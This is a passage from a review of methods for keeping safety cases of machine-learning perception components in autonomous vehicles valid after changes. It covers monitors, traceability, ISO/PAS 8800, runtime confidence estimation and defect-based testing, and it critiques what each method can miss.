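The 2022 method starts when an engineer records a change in the input space. If customers gradually drive more at night, no engineer has recorded a change, so the analysis doesn't start. Other researchers' methods start from different events, such as a retrained network or a sensor reading on the road, so they detect different changes.

### Evidence that software can recompute

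Burton, a co-author of the 2022 paper, also worked that year on a method for factory vehicles, described in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022). The example is a driverless vehicle that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle in its camera images. Corridor widths and vehicle speeds differ between factories, so a safety case that holds in one factory may not hold in another.

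The method checks only the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the GSN diagram. If all of them remain valid after a change, the goals above should too, provided the argument has no gaps. Cheng and colleagues therefore try to turn each one into a metric or a logical formula that software can evaluate.

Their example concerns ghost objects and the rear-end collisions they could cause. The safety case treats ghost objects as a performance problem only, because it assumes that the vehicle behind keeps its distance. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

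∀t: gap(t) ≥ B ∧ ghost(t) ∧ fusion(t) → ∀t′ ∈ [t, t + T]: gap(t′) > 0

Here *B* is the longest braking distance of the vehicle behind, and *T* is the longest time the front vehicle needs to brake. *Ghost* is true when the network reports a non-existent object, and *fusion* is true when the combined sensor data also indicate an object close ahead. In words, if the vehicle behind is at least its braking distance away when a false detection occurs, a gap remains between the vehicles while the front one brakes.

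Cheng and colleagues give each term a few keywords, which they call semantic tags. *B*, for instance, has the tags "rear-agent" and "braking distance". After a change, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the tool highlights evidence that has become invalid. In an invented example, vehicles slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and a new factory lets them travel at 3 metres per second instead of 2. Their braking distance rises from 2 metres to 4.5, so a factory rule to keep 3 metres apart no longer satisfies the condition on the left of the formula.

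If all the evidence still holds after a change, the engineers only update the stored values. If some of it no longer holds, they try to restore it, perhaps by collecting more data. Sometimes they have to restructure the argument itself because it no longer fits. This would happen if they replaced a network that detects objects with one that classifies every pixel, because the new network would make different kinds of error.

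The formulas and tags can also be wrong or incomplete. The printed formula, which Cheng and colleagues describe as substantially simplified, checks the gap only until the front vehicle has stopped. If the vehicle behind reacts late, it could hit the front vehicle a moment after that, and the formula would still be true. A wet floor would lengthen *B*, but a search for "floor" finds nothing if nobody used that tag. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype but did not measure how often it misses affected evidence.

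### Retraining without starting over

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) want the work of renewing a safety case to match the size of the change. The term "transfer assurance" comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep many of a trained network's layers fixed and retrain the rest. Parts of the safety case would similarly stay fixed.

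The process begins before the system goes into service. Engineers search the assumptions, context and evidence in the safety case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed, and design monitors for them. For example, if a speech recogniser's training data contain only adult voices, a monitor should detect any other voice.

Another of their examples is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87, which is acceptable because the system encounters the object only once every ten hours. It would therefore make a mistake about once every 77 hours. If encounters became twice as frequent, so would mistakes, even though the network had not changed. A monitor that counts encounters could detect this, and a similar one could detect an increase in night driving.

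The network's output is harder to monitor, because a system in operation usually has no correct answer to compare it with. Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect checks. If GPS places a car on a British motorway, a detected 30 mph sign is probably a false positive. A pedestrian detected in one video frame but not the next also suggests a failure.

The impact analysis starts when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. Picardi and colleagues expect people to do this analysis, using their knowledge of the safety case and of why each monitor exists. Cârlan's 2022 method automates more of this step, but someone must first notice the change. The two approaches could be combined, with a monitor detecting the change and Cârlan's method tracing its effects.

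Restricting where the system operates may be enough to keep the safety case valid without retraining. If engineers do retrain, they repeat only some of the activities in AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage process for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. To add a new subclass of objects, for example, they would have to justify the new data and labels, but might not need new assurance work on the old data or the layers that retraining leaves unchanged.

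Even if some layers stay fixed, the retrained layers can change the output for any image, so engineers would at least have to rerun the old tests. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partial assurance of such models. They also lack guidance on when to collect new data, label subclasses or narrow the scope.

### Links through datasets and vehicle development

Two other lines of work focus on the records that connect a change to its consequences. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) proposes modelling the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's own motion, the motion of other road users, and environmental conditions such as a minimum light level. A mapping then links each scenario to the recordings that show it.

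Rabe wants to use this mapping to check whether the data cover the ODD, whether each scenario has enough data points, and whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. In the invented example about night driving, rainy nights would fail the first check and clear nights would fail the second. The third check might flag the enlarged test set, because night driving makes up a larger share of the test set than of actual driving.

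The mapping would also let engineers remove recordings outside the ODD to reduce the resources needed for training. They should probably archive these recordings, since a later extension of the ODD could make them relevant again. The proposal is for a doctoral thesis, and Rabe still plans to use public driving datasets to measure how much data engineers can remove without harming performance.

Standards have started to cover this area too. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning. It sets out a life cycle for datasets that includes a safety analysis, requirements, design and implementation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework along these lines that includes dataset maintenance. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on measures during operation, according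 to an overview by Jama Software (2025).

The requirements relevant to changes concern the input space and whatever depends on it. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that engineers may have to refine the input space and the safety requirements after later design work, tests or safety analysis. They have to trace each refined requirement to its origin, such as a higher-level requirement or a known weakness. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, they must report this to the team developing the wider system. This rule would apply to a detector that performs well by day but badly at night.

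Hawkins' example is a detector for stop signs, and it shows why the origin of a requirement matters. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then derive the permissible miss rate from the number of signs they expect the car to pass. Suppose the limit is one missed sign and the car passes 100, which allows a miss rate of 1%. In a town where it passes 400 signs over the same distance, the permissible rate falls to 0.25%. The signs may look identical in both places, so a check of the images alone would not reveal that the requirement had changed. (Hawkins does not give these figures.)

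Workflow+, a framework from McMaster University developed with General Motors, applies the same idea of recorded links to the development of a whole vehicle. *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety experts first model the planned processes, their work products and the constraints they must satisfy. Engineers then fill in this model as they carry out the plan. When a work product changes, the framework's software can follow the links to the processes that used it and to their results.

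Annable and colleagues also keep the details of the system out of the argument where they can. A checkable safety case needs a separate goal for each hazard, but Workflow+ can cover all the hazards with a single claim and leave the details of each one in the evidence. Adding a hazard then doesn't change the structure of the argument, and the software checks whether the new entry satisfies the constraints. To see how the system handles a particular hazard, a reader has to follow the links to the evidence.

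The group was motivated by software updates that manufacturers send to cars remotely. No mechanic is present to check the result, and the same update may go to many variants of a car. In May 2024, support for product families and semi-automatic generation of arguments were still in development. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024), also by Annable and colleagues, cites Cârlan's 2022 paper and demonstrates impact analysis with Workflow+.

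A product line with *n* optional features can contain up to 2ⁿ products, which is more than a million for 20 features. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* proposes keeping one safety case for the whole family, with labels showing which parts apply to which products, instead of analysing each product separately. Its worked example is a family of medical devices, not a machine-learning component.

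### Checking assumptions in operation

Because a car's surroundings can change within minutes, some methods recompute confidence in the safety case while the car drives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance at fortiss, Cârlan's former institute, developed such a method for automated valet parking in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025). The driver leaves the car at a handover point, and the car must find its own way to a parking space without hitting a pedestrian.

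The researchers start from a possible collision and trace its causes to measurable conditions. For example, fog can prevent the detector from seeing a person, and a wet surface can lengthen the braking distance. They put these conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The network also includes estimates of how complete the data are, how uncertain the detector is and how adequate the tests were. Experts supply the first probabilities, which simulation data can later refine.

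When the sensors report rain, the software updates the probabilities using the rule:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

Here *q* is the statement of interest, such as "the detector is reliable", and *e* is what the sensors report. As an invented example, suppose it rains 20% of the time, and it rains while the detector is reliable 14% of the time. Once the sensors report rain, confidence that the detector is reliable is 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%.

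Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator with changing weather. They do not compare the confidence values with the detector's actual error rate, so it is unclear whether a score of 70% means that the detector works 70% of the time. One input, data coverage, is the number of times relevant scenarios appear divided by the total number of samples, so 1,000 images of the same relevant scenario would score 100%. For another input, they use software to learn the limits of the ODD from simulations, but two of the printed rules conflict. For the same light, fog and sun angle, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is inside the ODD under one rule and outside it under the other.

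Cârlan took up monitoring in her later work at Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers of autonomous vehicles. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a self-driving system is safe enough in its operational design domain (ODD). The argument has three main branches: the organisation has a sound safety culture, engineers designed the system rigorously, and the operator deals with hazards found in use. The top nine levels of the argument are public.

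Wagner and Carlan want safety cases to be "live". The links in a live safety case always lead to the latest version of each test result or other work product, and software detects how a change affects the argument. To detect these effects, they point to the 2022 method, which they describe as sound, although its soundness depends on complete annotations of the links.

They also attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Unlike evidence, which supports a claim, these indicators show that it might be false. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, can give a warning before an accident. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure what has already gone wrong.

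The share of driving done at night would be a useful leading indicator for the invented pedestrian detector, because the detector's average miss rate stays within the limit only while that share is at most one-sixth. Wagner and Cârlan suggest that the response to a serious violation could include grounding the fleet while engineers look for the cause.

They describe both the indicators and the automated impact analysis as time-consuming and difficult to implement. The people who approve the safety case would also have to approve these, and the company would need a process for weighing safety against keeping its vehicles in service. Wagner (2026) has since used the framework to assess developers' safety cases. His method, described in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, compares developers' arguments with previously reviewed safety cases, including the Open Autonomy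 Safety Case, and he has applied it to several developers.

### Hazards that nobody has modelled

All these methods depend on someone having recorded the right information beforehand:

| Approach | What starts the analysis | What it checks | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas and tags (Cheng and colleagues) | A reported change or incident | Whether each piece of evidence still holds | An effect that no formula or tag covers |
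| Transfer assurance (Picardi and colleagues) | An alarm or a plan to retrain | Monitored conditions, then the safety case by hand | A condition without a monitor |
| Dataset links (Rabe) | A comparison of the data with the ODD | Coverage, amount and balance of data | A scenario missing from the ODD model |
| Workflow+ (Annable and colleagues) | A changed work product | Links and constraints | A dependency missing from the plan |
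| Runtime confidence (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance) | New sensor readings | Probabilities for the current conditions | A condition missing from the hazard analysis |
| Live safety case (Wagner and Carlan) | A changed work product or an indicator violation | Effects on claims, and indicator limits | A link without annotations or a claim without a suitable indicator |

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* includes a formal rule that helps to explain the problem. Suppose a claim covers a set of situations *S*, and engineers divide it into smaller claims about the sets X₁ to Xₙ. The division is complete only if:

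S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

If *S* includes fog but none of the smaller sets does, software can find the gap. But if the engineers forgot fog when they defined *S*, the check still passes.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Cârlan (2024) tested a network that identifies railway tracks in images. They counted how many pairs of labels, such as a type of weather and an object, appeared together in the data. By this count the dataset was almost complete, with 712 of the 714 possible pairs, but its weather labels covered only sunny, rainy and cloudy conditions.

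When Sahu and Cârlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The score measures how well the areas the network marks overlap with the correct ones. Real fog could have a larger or smaller effect. The coverage figure did not reveal the problem, because it counted only combinations of labels that the engineers had chosen.

Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests after a change, in case the argument has gaps. This can reveal an effect that the links missed, but only if the tests include the relevant condition, which in this example is fog.

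Sahu and Cârlan instead look for test data that make the network fail. Engineers choose a type of defect, measure whether the test data are likely to reveal it, add new samples and see whether performance drops. They then repeat the process for other types. For a stop-sign detector, adding artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.33% to 32.6%. This approach can uncover weaknesses that the existing safety case does not mention, but someone still has to think of conditions such as snow or choose a method that generates unfamiliar images.

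Sahu and Cârlan recommend a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs during operation, to cover cases the tests miss. With such a monitor, the detector missed 7.9% of signs in the snowy images that were not rejected. That is a large improvement, but they do not report how many images the monitor rejected. A monitor could also achieve a low miss rate by rejecting nearly every image, and the car would then need another safe way to respond.

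Lagging indicators do not require anyone to predict the cause of a failure. A rise in near misses can reveal a hazard that no one has modelled, though only after it has put people at risk. Picardi and colleagues suggest watching for unusually frequent emergency stops, or for cases where the car hands control back to the driver. These events may come before an accident, but engineers then have to work out what caused them.

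The methods in the table come with examples and prototypes but no error rates. The closest recent measurements are for changes to written requirements. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) used language models to predict which requirements a change would affect. On two datasets, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and engineers would have had to inspect only 3.0% of all requirements. Adding domain knowledge raised the share found to 95.8% and the share to inspect to 3.4%.

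In a project with 1,000 requirements, an engineer would therefore inspect only about 34, but the analysis would miss about one affected requirement in 24. That may be acceptable for planning, but engineers would need another check before relying on the result in a safety case. Newer models may do better, but a safety argument also contains evidence and assumptions, which this study did not test.
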